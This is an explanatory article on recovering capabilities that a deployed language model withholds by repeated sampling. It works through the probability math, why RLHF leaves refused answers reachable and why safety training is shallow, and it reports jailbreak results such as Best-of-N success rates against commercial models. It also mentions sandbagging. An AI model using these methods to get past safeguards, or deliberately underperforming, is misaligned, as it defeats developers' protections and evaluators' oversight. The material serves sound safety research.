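# Repeated sampling and selection as a way to recover capabilities that a deployed AI model withholds

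## What does it mean to recover a withheld capability by sampling?

Repeated sampling means sending a language model the same request many times and keeping only the answers that pass some test. Programmers use it to get working code from a model that usually writes broken code. It also matters for AI safety because it can recover outputs that developers have deliberately made very rare. An output that appears in one of every thousand answers, on average, will almost certainly appear at least once in five thousand.

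A withheld behaviour is an output that a model could produce but that its training, instructions or own tendencies suppress. Recovering it by sampling means drawing answers from the deployed system until one shows the behaviour, without retraining the model or looking inside it. The deployed system is the model as users reach it, together with its sampling settings, filters, usage limits and monitoring.

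### One answer as one random draw

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens of thousands, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive probabilities that add up to 1. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares choosing a token to throwing a dart at a line of length 1, divided into one piece per token, each as long as that token's probability. The token whose piece the dart hits is added to the text, and the model repeats the process with the longer text.

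The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the probabilities of all possible answers to one prompt make up the output distribution. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.45 at every step, a sequence of ten such tokens comes up about once in 2,900 draws. Any particular wording is therefore rare. Recovering a withheld behaviour depends instead on the total probability of all the answers that would count as showing it, which is called the single-sample probability, p.

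Whoever runs the model can change the probabilities before each token is sampled. The temperature setting divides all the scores by a number T before the softmax. T = 1 changes nothing, a higher T evens out the probabilities, and a lower T makes the likely tokens even likelier. If, as a simplification, the first token settles whether the model refuses, and the refusing opening has a probability of 99.9% against 0.1% for the answering one, then the answering opening rises to about 3% at T = 2 and falls to about one in a million at T = 0.5. But a higher temperature also makes nonsense tokens more likely at every later step. Even at T = 1, Aboulalaâ calculates, if implausible tokens together have a 3% probability at each step, an answer of 500 tokens is practically certain to contain at least one, and the model has to carry on from it.

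As T approaches 0, the procedure becomes greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. Every answer to a given prompt is then the same, so p for that prompt is either 0 or 1.

Truncation can reduce a token's probability to zero, which temperature alone never does. Under top-p sampling, which Aboulalaâ describes as the default in deployed conversational systems, the software keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a set threshold and discards the rest. If the threshold is 0.95 and a token that opens a refusal has a probability of 0.96, the set contains only that token, and repeated sampling will never produce another opening. Providers differ in how much control they give users over these settings. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* documents the limits for the model of that name, which Anthropic launched in June 2026. It allows only a temperature of 1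 and a top-p threshold of at least 0.99, so users of that service cannot choose greedy decoding and always sample at random.

### Keeping what passes

The statistical idea is older than language models. In *Various Techniques Used in Connection With Random Digits*, first printed in 1951, John von Neumann (1961) explained how to get fair decisions from a biased coin. The coin is tossed twice. Heads then tails counts as heads, tails then heads counts as tails, and if the two tosses match, they are discarded and the coin is tossed twice again. If the coin lands heads with probability h, the first order has probability h(1 − h) and the second has probability (1 − h)h. These are equal whatever h is, so the decisions are exactly fair. Because matching tosses are discarded, a fair coin needs four tosses per decision on average, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten needs about eleven.

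The general method, rejection sampling, works the same way. We draw from a distribution we have and discard whatever fails a test, so that what remains follows the distribution we want. To get random numbers between 0 and 1 that follow some density f, we scale f by a factor a so that af(x) never exceeds 1, pick two uniform random numbers X and Y, and keep X only if Y is no greater than af(X). Von Neumann pointed out that the method's efficiency depends on how often the test accepts. He also noticed that we can often run the test without calculating f. If af(x) is the height of a quarter circle, we can check whether X² + Y² exceeds 1 instead of calculating a square root. This second point applies fairly well to language models, since whoever tests the answers has to recognise a good one but need not be able to write it.

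*From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of methods for producing text with language models, gives the example of JSON, a strict data format. Nobody can list all valid JSON strings, but a program can check any one of them, so one can draw strings from the model and reject the invalid ones. Let P(y) be the probability that a single draw gives the answer y, and let p be the total probability of the answers that pass the test. After rejection, each passing answer has probability P(y)/p and each failing answer has probability zero, so the passing answers keep the same odds relative to each other. Because the test only removes failing answers and writes none of its own, a recovered answer is evidence about the model, at least as long as the selector (the person, program or model that decides which answers to keep) makes no mistakes and does not itself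 leak the solution.

Best-of-N is closely related to rejection sampling and often confused with it. It draws a fixed number N of answers, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. It always stops and returns an answer, even when all N are bad, whereas rejection sampling never returns a failing answer but, as Welleck and colleagues note, is not guaranteed to stop. This difference hardly matters with a pass-or-fail score, because best-of-N then succeeds exactly when at least one of the N draws passes. It matters more with a graded score, where Welleck and colleagues warn that at large N the highest-scoring answer can be an undesirable one that happens to score well. Best-of-N can only pick an answer that appears among the N draws, so it cannot make any particular answer more than N times as likely as it was in a single draw.

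### How long one has to wait

Suppose each draw succeeds independently with probability p, and let E be the average number of draws up to and including the first success. The first draw fails with probability 1 − p, and an average of E more draws are then needed. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p.

If one draw succeeds with probability p, all N draws fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N.

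If each draw has probability p = 0.001 of showing the behaviour, it first appears after 1,000 draws on average, but 1,000 draws give only a 63% chance of seeing it. A 95% chance requires 0.999^N to be at most 0.05. Since ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 is just over 2,994, that takes 2,995 draws. For small p, the number of draws needed for a 95% chance is always close to 3/p.

| Single-sample probability p | Average wait, 1/p | Draws for a 50% chance | Draws for a 95% chance |
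|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 7 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 69 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 6,932 | 29,956 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 693,147 | 2,995,731 |

By the same arithmetic, a tester who draws ten answers to a prompt has about a 1% chance of seeing a behaviour with p = 0.001, and will very probably report that the model does not do it.

### Four ways of withholding

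The size of p depends on what holds the behaviour back. The most common cause is trained refusal. Developers train a model further on examples of declining certain requests, which shifts probability from answers to refusals. Unlearning is further training that aims to remove the knowledge itself. If it succeeds, p drops to the rate that guessing would achieve, but whether it succeeds has to be tested by experiment. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, cite a growing body of work in which harmlessness training and unlearning often only hid a capability that a suitable prompt could still bring out.

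A model can also withhold a capability by sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. It might do this strategically, to avoid a good test result, or because someone trained it to. Greenblatt and colleagues built models of the second kind, which show a skill only when the prompt contains a password. Unlike a refusal, which is easy to recognize, a poor answer from a sandbagging model looks like any other poor answer.

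Filters outside the model, by contrast, leave its output distribution unchanged. A request filter that blocks a given prompt will normally block it every time, so p is zero for the deployed system however readily the model would have answered. An output filter checks each draw separately. If the model produces forbidden text in one answer out of ten, and the filter misses one such text in a hundred, the system as a whole has p = 0.001. Some systems replace the answer altogether. According to LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support*, a software vendor's page that relays details from Anthropic, Opus 4.8 answers flagged cybersecurity and biology requests sent to Claude Fable 5. Resampling such a request therefore draws from Opus 4.8's distribution instead of Fable 5's.

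### Exhibiting a capability and possessing it

Greenblatt and colleagues give an informal account of capabilities that partly answers whether a model that succeeds once in a thousand draws has the capability. A system exhibits a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a set of inputs representative of the task. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it for some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply what is missing. For translating French words, a request to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt that includes a French–English dictionary is not. The capability is hidden from any developer or auditor who does not know which prompt brings it out. On this account, it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because there may always be an untried prompt that would bring it out.

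A model does not exhibit a behaviour that has p = 0.001 on a given prompt. Whether the model possesses the behaviour is less clear, because the definition covers the choice of prompt but not the number of draws. If some other reasonable prompt would produce the behaviour regularly, the model possesses it. Otherwise, strictly, it does not, even though a user with a reliable selector and 2,995 attempts will obtain the behaviour 95% of the time. Greenblatt and colleagues scored their own models on the answer at temperature 0, which does not count such rare successes.

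A capability requires more than a non-zero probability of success. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random with equal probability. UNIFORM can produce any text, yet very few claims about what it is able to do are true. On their account, a capability requires success that is reliable and not a coincidence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, UNIFORM produces a given 100-token answer about once in 10^470 draws, or once in 10^458 if a trillion different wordings count as correct. Luck therefore cannot explain a language model that writes a correct answer of that length once in a thousand draws. On a multiple-choice question with four options, however, guessing succeeds 250 times in a thousand, so one success in a thousand draws is no sign of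 knowledge (though a score so far below chance would suggest that something steers the model away from the right option).

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) includes a comparison with chance in its formal definition of a capability. A capability is present if average performance over many inputs and prompts stays significantly above a baseline and holds up under small changes of wording. The paper calls a capability latent if steering or prompting can elicit it, and absent if the model would need further training to acquire it. A model that produces a successful long answer once in a thousand draws could count as having the capability, since the baseline is practically zero, but only if similar requests have similar success rates.

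How much reliability to demand depends on the purpose. Harding and Sharadin grant that for some harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, any occurrence at all may be a concern. They also count the sampling procedure and the filters among the background conditions of a test. This seems right for repeated sampling, which changes the conditions but not the model, so a statement about the result has to include those conditions. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim which omits how the testers elicited it is really a claim about a testing configuration. Saying only that the model can do something is thus close to uninformative here. A claim that another person can check would state, for example, that the model does it once in a thousand draws on a given prompt, at temperature 1, as judged by a given test.

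### What sampling needs in order to work

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N approaches 1 as N grows, provided that p is above zero. In practice, p must be large enough to make success likely within a feasible number of samples. In *Large Language Monkeys*, a study of repeated sampling on mathematics and programming problems, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) observe that any model that gives every sequence some probability would solve every problem with unlimited samples. But in the study's tests, the Pythia models, a family of small open models, solved none of the competitive programming problems with 10,000 samples per problem.

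Each draw also needs fresh randomness. If a system decodes greedily, or stores its first reply and serves it again, plain resampling fails because repeating exactly the same prompt returns N copies of one draw. Varied-prompt sampling, which randomly changes the wording of the request each time, may still succeed, and p is then an average over the wordings.

To recover a capability by sampling, a person or an automated checker must recognise the correct answer among the samples. Brown and colleagues call this requirement precision and distinguish it from coverage, the share of problems on which at least one sample is correct. A machine can check computer programs and formal proofs. But a person looking for a fact they do not already know may have one true answer among a thousand samples and no way to tell which it is.

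Finally, the system has to permit enough attempts. With p = 0.001 and a limit of 100 draws, the chance of at least one success is under 10%. Monitoring may cut the attempts short sooner, since a long run of identical requests is not hard to notice.

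## Why does training a model to withhold something leave it within reach of sampling?

Developers usually begin safety training with a model that already gives the unwanted answers, and the training makes those answers less likely. For the most common kind of training, a formula describes how much less likely they become in the ideal case. Under that formula, any answer the model could give before training keeps a probability above zero.

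### Training as reweighting

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model that predicts which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model to earn a high reward without drifting far from where it started. For a given prompt, let P₀(y) be the probability that the original model gives the answer y, P(y) the probability under the model in training, and r(y) the reward. The training aims to maximise

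(average of r(y) over answers drawn from P) − β · KL(P‖P₀).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖P₀) is the average of ln(P(y)/P₀(y)) over the same draws. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes divergence from P₀.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the best solution in a few lines. Define a new distribution

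P*(y) = P₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of P₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β ln(P*(y)/P₀(y)) + β ln Z. If we substitute this for r(y) in the objective, P₀ cancels and the objective becomes β ln Z − β · KL(P‖P*). Only the second term depends on P, and it is at its best when P equals P*. Ideal training therefore multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales the results. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) adds the condition that Z must be finite, which always holds if the rewards have an upper limit.

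Every answer that the original model could give keeps some probability, because the exponential of a finite number is never zero. This depends on the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without it the best solution puts all the probability on the answers with the highest reward. With the penalty, they read the formula as a Bayesian update, in which the original model is the prior and the reward is evidence. A low reward counts against an answer but cannot rule it out. They also consider a hard rule, such as a ban on curse words, which gives every forbidden text zero probability. A language model can only approximate that distribution, because its softmax gives every token a positive probability.

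Suppose the original model answers some request with probability 0.9 and refuses with probability 0.1, and answering earns 8β less reward than refusing. Training multiplies the odds of answering, originally 9 to 1, by exp(−8), or about 1/2,981. The new odds are 0.00302 to 1, so the single-sample probability p of an answer is about 0.003, or one draw in 332. A single draw will almost certainly produce a refusal, but 994 draws give a 95% chance of at least one answer.

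### Reversing the reweighting

Someone who knew the rewards could recover the whole original distribution by rejection sampling. Von Neumann's rule, as *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) states it for two distributions, keeps each draw with a probability equal to the ratio of the wanted probability to the available one, divided by an upper limit M on that ratio. Here the ratio is

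P₀(y)/P*(y) = Z · exp(−r(y)/β),

which is largest for the answer with the lowest reward, r_min. Setting M to that largest value gives a simple rule: keep a drawn answer with probability exp(−(r(y) − r_min)/β). Z has cancelled, so nobody has to calculate it. The rule always keeps the answers that training suppressed most, and it discards the others in exactly the proportion in which training had favoured them.

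Each kept response takes M draws on average. Z is an average of exp(r(y)/β), so it cannot exceed exp(r_max/β), where r_max is the highest reward. M is therefore at most exp((r_max − r_min)/β). In the example, we keep every answer to the request and one refusal in 2,981. We then keep one response per 299 draws, well within the bound of 2,981, and nine in ten of the kept responses are answers, as in the original model.

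The bound also means that ideal training can reduce the probability p of any one behaviour by at most a factor of exp(reward range/β). *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) finds the same kind of exponential growth in the number of draws needed for the opposite task, which is to imitate the trained model by rejecting draws from the original one.

Outsiders rarely know the rewards used in training. Rafailov and colleagues show that β ln(P*(y)/P₀(y)) equals the reward up to a constant, so anyone who can calculate both models' probabilities can work out the rewards. But that person could also sample from the original model directly, so reversing the training exactly matters mainly in theory. Recovering one withheld answer takes only a test that recognises it and, on average, 1/p draws, where p is the probability that a single draw produces it.

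The withheld answer that finally appears after repeated sampling should also be of normal quality. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, analyze the case where the reward is either 0 or 1. The reweighting multiplies the probabilities of all answers with the same reward by the same factor, so their relative odds don't change. If the reward model gives all the withheld answers the same low reward, the one that appears is typical of what the original model would have produced.

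### How one unusual opening carries the rest

The formula treats an answer as a single object, but a model writes it token by token. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens. They compared the original and safety-trained versions of two open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, on the 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI benchmark. The safety-trained Llama began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and the safety-trained Gemma began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

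To compare the original and trained models token by token, Qi and colleagues first obtained a harmful answer to every instruction from a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo without working safeguards. At each position in an answer, they gave both models the preceding tokens and calculated the KL divergence between their predictions for the next one. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, so once a harmful answer is under way, the trained model continues it much as the original would.

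The researchers also let the trained Llama finish the answers. Its rate of harmful outputs rose from near zero with no tokens supplied to 42.1% after five and 57.0% after forty. For the original Llama, which has no safety training, the rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1% when its response had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot".

This matters for sampling because p is roughly the probability of a non-refusing opening times the probability that a harmful answer follows it. If 1% of draws open without a refusal and half of those continue to a full answer, p is 0.5%, and the average wait is 200 draws. Had training instead made each of 100 successive tokens just 10% less likely, the complete answer would have become about 38,000 times rarer. (The measured rates are only a guide to the second factor, since the openings came from another model, and a model's own rare openings may be more hesitant.)

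Qi and colleagues trace the pattern to the training data. People who write model responses for training do not start a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model earns rewards on its own responses, so once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it is rarely penalized for what comes after a different opening. Training that reached the ideal optimum would also change what follows a harmful opening. Suppose that, after such an opening, the original model turned back and refused once in a thousand times, and that late refusals earned the same reward as immediate ones. With the reward gap of the earlier example, reweighting would multiply the odds of turning back by 2,981, to about 3 to 1.

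To test this explanation, the researchers trained Llama further on ordinary harmless requests mixed with 256 examples in which a refusal interrupts a harmful answer, up to 100 tokens in. When the first five tokens of a harmful answer were supplied, the rate of harmful answers fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. The researchers also sampled answers under varied settings, and the success rate of this method fell from 54.9% to 11.3% on HEx-PHI and from 84.3% to 1.0% on a second set of instructions. The shallowness of the original training therefore seems to explain much of what random sampling could obtain from this model, though sampling still sometimes succeeded after the deeper training.

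### What later work confirmed and changed

Later papers explain why the effect of training stops so early in the text. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes this to how language models learn from sequences. With any of the usual alignment methods, the learning signal is concentrated on early tokens, partly because they influence every later prediction.

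Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem based on a related idea in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They assume that, after the first few tokens of a response, the original model gives the next token of that response a probability above 1 − ε. They also assume a limit C on how strongly the model's parameters affect its token scores. Under these assumptions, the gradient of the later token probabilities, which determines how training changes them, is smaller than C√(2ε) at the start of training. For example, a model that has written "I cannot" already gives the rest of the refusal a high probability, so training initially changes that probability little. Real models meet the first assumption only loosely. In tests of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but levelled off far below 1.

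Lyu and colleagues also found that depth is only part of the problem. When they inserted a short harmful passage at a random point in a refusal, the model could switch to a harmful answer, even after many tokens of refusing. Whether plain resampling benefits from this depends on how often a model would generate such a passage on its own, which the experiment does not show.

Safety training affects a model's internal state beyond the first tokens of an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a signal of harmfulness persists in that state throughout a harmful answer. Researchers can read the signal clearly if they insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, but hardly at all from the tokens of the answer itself.

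Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the parameters that a model needs to write harmful answers. Setting about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all parameters to zero sharply reduced harmful answers, even when the researchers supplied the opening of the answer, and left most other abilities largely intact. If they also removed the ability to refuse, the model often produced incoherent text. Harmful generation could be separated this cleanly from other abilities mainly in models with safety training, so the training had evidently reorganised more than the opening words, which weakens the view of safety training as a thin layer of refusals. But this reorganisation does not make sampling any harder, because the parameters keep producing harmful answers until somebody removes them. Even after removal, further training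 on harmful examples largely restored the behaviour, which suggests that the knowledge had survived, as it often does after deliberate unlearning.

*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still described the safety training of current models as shallow. It proposes training a model to assess a request first and then commit to a decision. The difference between the trained and untrained versions then spreads over the whole assessment and peaks around the decision. This training made the reply itself more resistant, but overwriting the decision could still make the reply safer or less safe, so a rare wrong decision could still determine the rest of the answer.

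### The theorem of Wolf and colleagues

A different argument concerns prompts. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that, under certain assumptions, some prompt will bring out a suppressed behaviour however rare it is without one. They score each sentence for a behaviour such as politeness from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and make three assumptions:

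- The model without a prompt is a mixture αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊ of an ill-behaved and a well-behaved component, where α may be tiny but is above zero.
- The ill-behaved component has an average score of at most γ, a negative number, whatever prompt comes before.
- The two components remain distinguishable. After any number of sentences drawn from P₋, the average KL divergence between their predictions for the next sentence is more than some positive number d. (Wolf and colleagues write β for d, which is unrelated to the β of the training penalty.)

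Then for every ε > 0 there is a prompt of

(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / d

sentences after which the model's average score is below γ + ε.

The proof uses Bayes' rule, by which a prompt s multiplies the odds of the ill-behaved component by P₋(s)/P₊(s). If the sentences of s come from P₋, each adds more than d to the log-odds on average, so after n sentences the odds grow roughly like α · exp(dn). The required length therefore grows only with the logarithm of 1/α.

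From experiments with Llama models, Wolf and colleagues suggest values of 18 to 30 for ln(1/α) and 5 to 20 for d. Without a prompt, the model draws from the ill-behaved component about once in 66 million times at ln(1/α) = 18 and about once in ten trillion at 30, so plain resampling would be close to hopeless. Yet with ε = 0.1, the formula gives a prompt length of one to seven sentences. A change of wording can raise p by many orders of magnitude, which is a strong reason to treat varied-prompt sampling separately from plain resampling.

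Wolf and colleagues extend the result to a developer who draws n responses and shows only the best-behaved one. This lengthens the required prompt by just (ln n)/d sentences, which for n = 1,000 is between about a third of a sentence and one and a half sentences.

Any model's distribution can be written as a mixture of two parts, but the theorem applies only if the parts remain distinguishable and the ill-behaved part stays ill-behaved after every prompt. Nobody knows how to extract such parts from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used separately fine-tuned models as stand-ins. A safety-trained Llama changed its behaviour after about three sentences, close to what they had estimated from the formula. But they had generated those sentences with the ill-behaved stand-in, and random rewording is not guaranteed to find similar ones. In the paper's abstract, they extend the claim to any behaviour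 with a finite probability, which is more than the theorem proves.

### Where the argument runs out

A positive probability can still be too small for sampling to find the answer, and the size of β alone can decide whether it is. Under the model of human preferences that Rafailov and colleagues use, the odds that people prefer one answer over another are exp(reward difference). If people prefer a refusal to an answer 99 times out of 100, the refusal's reward is higher by ln 99, or about 4.6. For a request that the original model answered nine times in ten, ideal training with β = 0.5 then leaves p, the probability of an answer, at one in 1,090. With β = 0.1, it is one in 10^19. Rafailov and colleagues used both values in their experiments, 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries. Sampling would find the answer within an afternoon at β = 0.5, but practically never at β = 0.1.

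Top-p sampling sets some tokens' probabilities to exactly zero, as do other truncation rules, such as keeping only the k most likely tokens or only those above a minimum probability. *Learning Natural Language Generation from Scratch* (2021) represents these rules as a factor of 1 for each token kept and 0 for the rest. Truncation can remove plausible tokens. In an example from *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022), the early language model GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96 after "My name", so top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95 excludes every other token, including "was".

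If the request with p = 0.003 has one opening token that leads to the refusal and another that leads to the answer, the refusing token has a probability of 0.997. A top-p threshold of 0.99, the strictest that AWS permits for Claude Fable 5, keeps only that token. The answer's probability falls to zero, and the average wait for it goes from 332 draws to infinity. This result is specific to one prompt in one deployed system. If a different wording lowered the refusing token's probability to 0.98, the threshold would also keep the answering token. The zero also isn't evidence of what the model would do without truncation.

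Real training also departs from the ideal optimum. Developers often limit drift by stopping early instead of adding an explicit penalty, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) doubts that the formal result holds in that case. A different penalty can change the conclusion too. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* studies one based on the χ² divergence, which grows with the square of the probability ratio. The optimum then multiplies P₀(y) by (r(y) − λ)/β if that is positive and by zero otherwise, where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every answer with a reward below λ therefore has probability zero.

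Even with a KL penalty, training can lose answers that the formula would keep. Wu and colleagues studied reinforcement learning that rewards correct solutions, mostly in mathematics and other reasoning tasks. Under ideal reweighting, the expected chance of at least one correct answer in k draws cannot fall for any k. But ProRL-1.5B-v2, one of the trained models they tested, gained 48 questions and lost 175 compared with its starting model, given the same number of attempts. On a leg-counting task, an earlier version of the trained model went from solving 28% of the questions with one attempt to 30% with 1,024, while the starting model went from 4% to 40%. Training was supposed to encourage these answers, or at least leave them alone, so the formula is an unreliable guide to how much probability remains for answers that developers set out to suppress.

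## How much refused content has repeated sampling obtained?

The formula for ideal training cannot predict how often a real model will give an answer its developers trained it to refuse, so researchers have measured this by asking repeatedly. In the best-known result, from December 2024, researchers made up to 10,000 attempts per request, varying the wording at random, and obtained harmful information for 78% of their requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 89% of those to GPT-4o. Repeating a request word for word obtained far less from models of that generation.

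### Asking the same thing again

In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-Source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) obtained refused answers from open models by varying the decoding settings. Qi and colleagues later sampled from Llama-2-7B in the same way. But changing the temperature changes the output distribution, so these tests do not show what repetition achieves by itself.

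In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Claude 3.5 Haiku then labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The share of requests whose 20 answers did not all get the same label ranged from 18.4% for Gemma 3 12B to 27.7% for Qwen 3 8B. Many of these requests varied only between refusal and partial help. If partial help counts as refusal, the average share across the four models drops from 24.9% to 11.4%.

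With the temperature fixed at 1, changing the seed altered the label for 12.6% to 23.6% of requests, depending on the model. At temperature 0, it altered the label for 4.9% to 12.0%, even though greedy decoding should give the same answer every time. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical texts for 73.4% of requests at temperature 0, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6%. The texts probably differed because rounding errors on graphics processors vary from run to run and can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. Some of the label changes came from the judge, Haiku, which gave different labels to identical texts in 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 cases at temperature 0.

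Larsen also estimated how many draws a persistent user would need to obtain full compliance. Of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, 454 produced full compliance at least once, and the median expected wait for these was two draws. In about half of the 454 cases, therefore, the model complied at least half the time. These are mostly borderline requests rather than rare failures. A test of 20 answers will usually miss requests that a model rarely grants. If the probability of compliance on a single sample is 0.001, 98% of such tests would show no compliance. Copyright was the least stable topic. The models complied with 45.9% of copyright requests, whereas their answers to requests about self-harm hardly varied.

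*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) samples 100 answers to each of 50 unchanged requests at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models. Three automatic graders found at least one success on 100%, 80% and 50% of the requests. Reading the answers by hand gave about 42%, or 21 of the 50. Repeated sampling gives the grader, as well as the model, more chances to make a mistake. A grader that wrongly counts one harmless answer in a hundred as a success would report success on 63% of requests even if all 100 answers to each were harmless.

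### Ten thousand attempts

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tested varied-prompt sampling on the leading models of the time. (To jailbreak a model is to get it to do what its safeguards should prevent.) They took 159 direct requests from HarmBench, leaving out those about copyright, and changed the wording at random before each attempt. GPT-4o graded the answers, and sampling stopped when it flagged one as harmful or when the attempts reached the limit. People then reviewed every flagged answer.

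An answer counted as a success if it gave information relevant to the harmful request, even if the information was incomplete. This is a weaker standard than requiring usable help, and nobody tested whether the instructions worked. However, Hughes and colleagues describe most of the successes as comprehensive.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered one of the 159 requests (0.6%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered none when each request was sent once in plain wording. The table gives the attack success rate after more attempts, which is the share of requests with at least one success. Its last column shows how often a prompt that had worked once worked again when the researchers sent it 100 more times.

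| Model | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts | Same prompt works again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64.1% | 85.1% | 94.9% | 26.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 65.8% | 84.8% | 92.5% | 44.7% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 74.4% | 88.7% | 24.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.2% | 62.7% | 78.0% | 46.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18.4% | 41.6% | 63.5% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.1% | 29.6% | 49.7% | 14.9% |

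The figures for 10,000 attempts are probably a little low, because a request counted as a failure if reviewers rejected the answer that ended its run, even though further attempts might have succeeded. However, the researchers switched off Google's optional safety filter for the Gemini models, so those two rows describe the models with less protection than some users encounter.

The method also worked with recorded speech and images of text. After 7,200 attempts, it had succeeded on 56% of requests given to GPT-4o as images, compared with 87% of those given as text, and on 71% of spoken requests to the voice version of GPT-4o.

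### What the controls show

Repetition alone explains only a small part of these results. Hughes and colleagues also sent each request 500 times without changing the wording. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, this obtained answers to about 7% of the requests, while varying the wording obtained answers to 24%, or 3.5 times as many. The paper gives factors of 22 and 3.5 for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its text and table swap the two models' results, so it is unclear which factor belongs to which model. Either way, repeating the same wording obtained answers to fewer than 20% of the requests from each of them.

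Hughes and colleagues attribute the difference to the variance that random wording adds to the input. Let q(w) be the probability that one attempt succeeds with the wording w. If every attempt uses a fresh random wording, each succeeds with probability equal to the average of q(w), and the expected number of attempts needed depends only on this average. Variance therefore doesn't help if it makes some wordings better and others equally worse. But if the model almost always refuses the original request, q is already close to zero for that wording, so new wordings can hardly lower it, and a few may raise it enormously.

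Suppose q is 0.0001 for the original wording and for 99% of the variants, and 0.3 for the remaining 1%. The average is about 0.0031, so the expected number of draws needed falls from 10,000 to about 320.

If the right wording matters this much, the random choice of tokens should matter less, and a second control supports this. When the researchers repeated the 10,000 varied attempts at temperature 0, the success rate fell by 0.7% for Claude 3 Opus and by 27.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, the largest fall. When they left the wording unchanged at temperature 0, 500 attempts did almost no better than the first, except on Gemini 1.5 Pro. A provider that forces greedy decoding (temperature 0) would therefore stop most plain resampling but do much less against varied wording.

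Prompts that had worked once usually failed when the researchers sent them again. Averaged over the six models in the table, they worked in 29% of draws at temperature 1 and 33% at temperature 0. (The paper's summaries give slightly different averages.) At temperature 0, most prompts either kept working or kept failing.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that the method exploits randomness in the system and does not discover reliably harmful prompts, but judging by their results, it seems to do some of both. Repeating a successful prompt worked 46% of the time on average, yet nearly half of the successes against Claude 3.5 Sonnet took more than 100 attempts. If the wording made no difference, repeating the prompts from those slow successes would work at most about 1% of the time. The remaining prompts would then have to work more than 80% of the time to produce the 46% average. At that rate,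 the first or second attempt would normally have succeeded, but many of the remaining successes took dozens of attempts. A wording that has worked must therefore be far better than a typical one, even though it still fails more often than not.

It remains unclear why some wordings succeed. The researchers found no significant relationship between the changes they made and the content of the request, and the models could not distinguish successful prompts from unsuccessful ones when asked to describe them. The difficulty of a request was more predictable, since requests that took many attempts on one model tended to take many on another, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8.

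*The Great Pretender* (2026) considers a stricter measure, which counts a request only if all k attempts succeed. A prompt that works 29% of the time would succeed on ten attempts in a row about four times in a million. The strict measure suits someone who needs a prompt that works on demand. For refused information, counting a request if any attempt succeeds seems right, because a person who gets the answer once can keep it.

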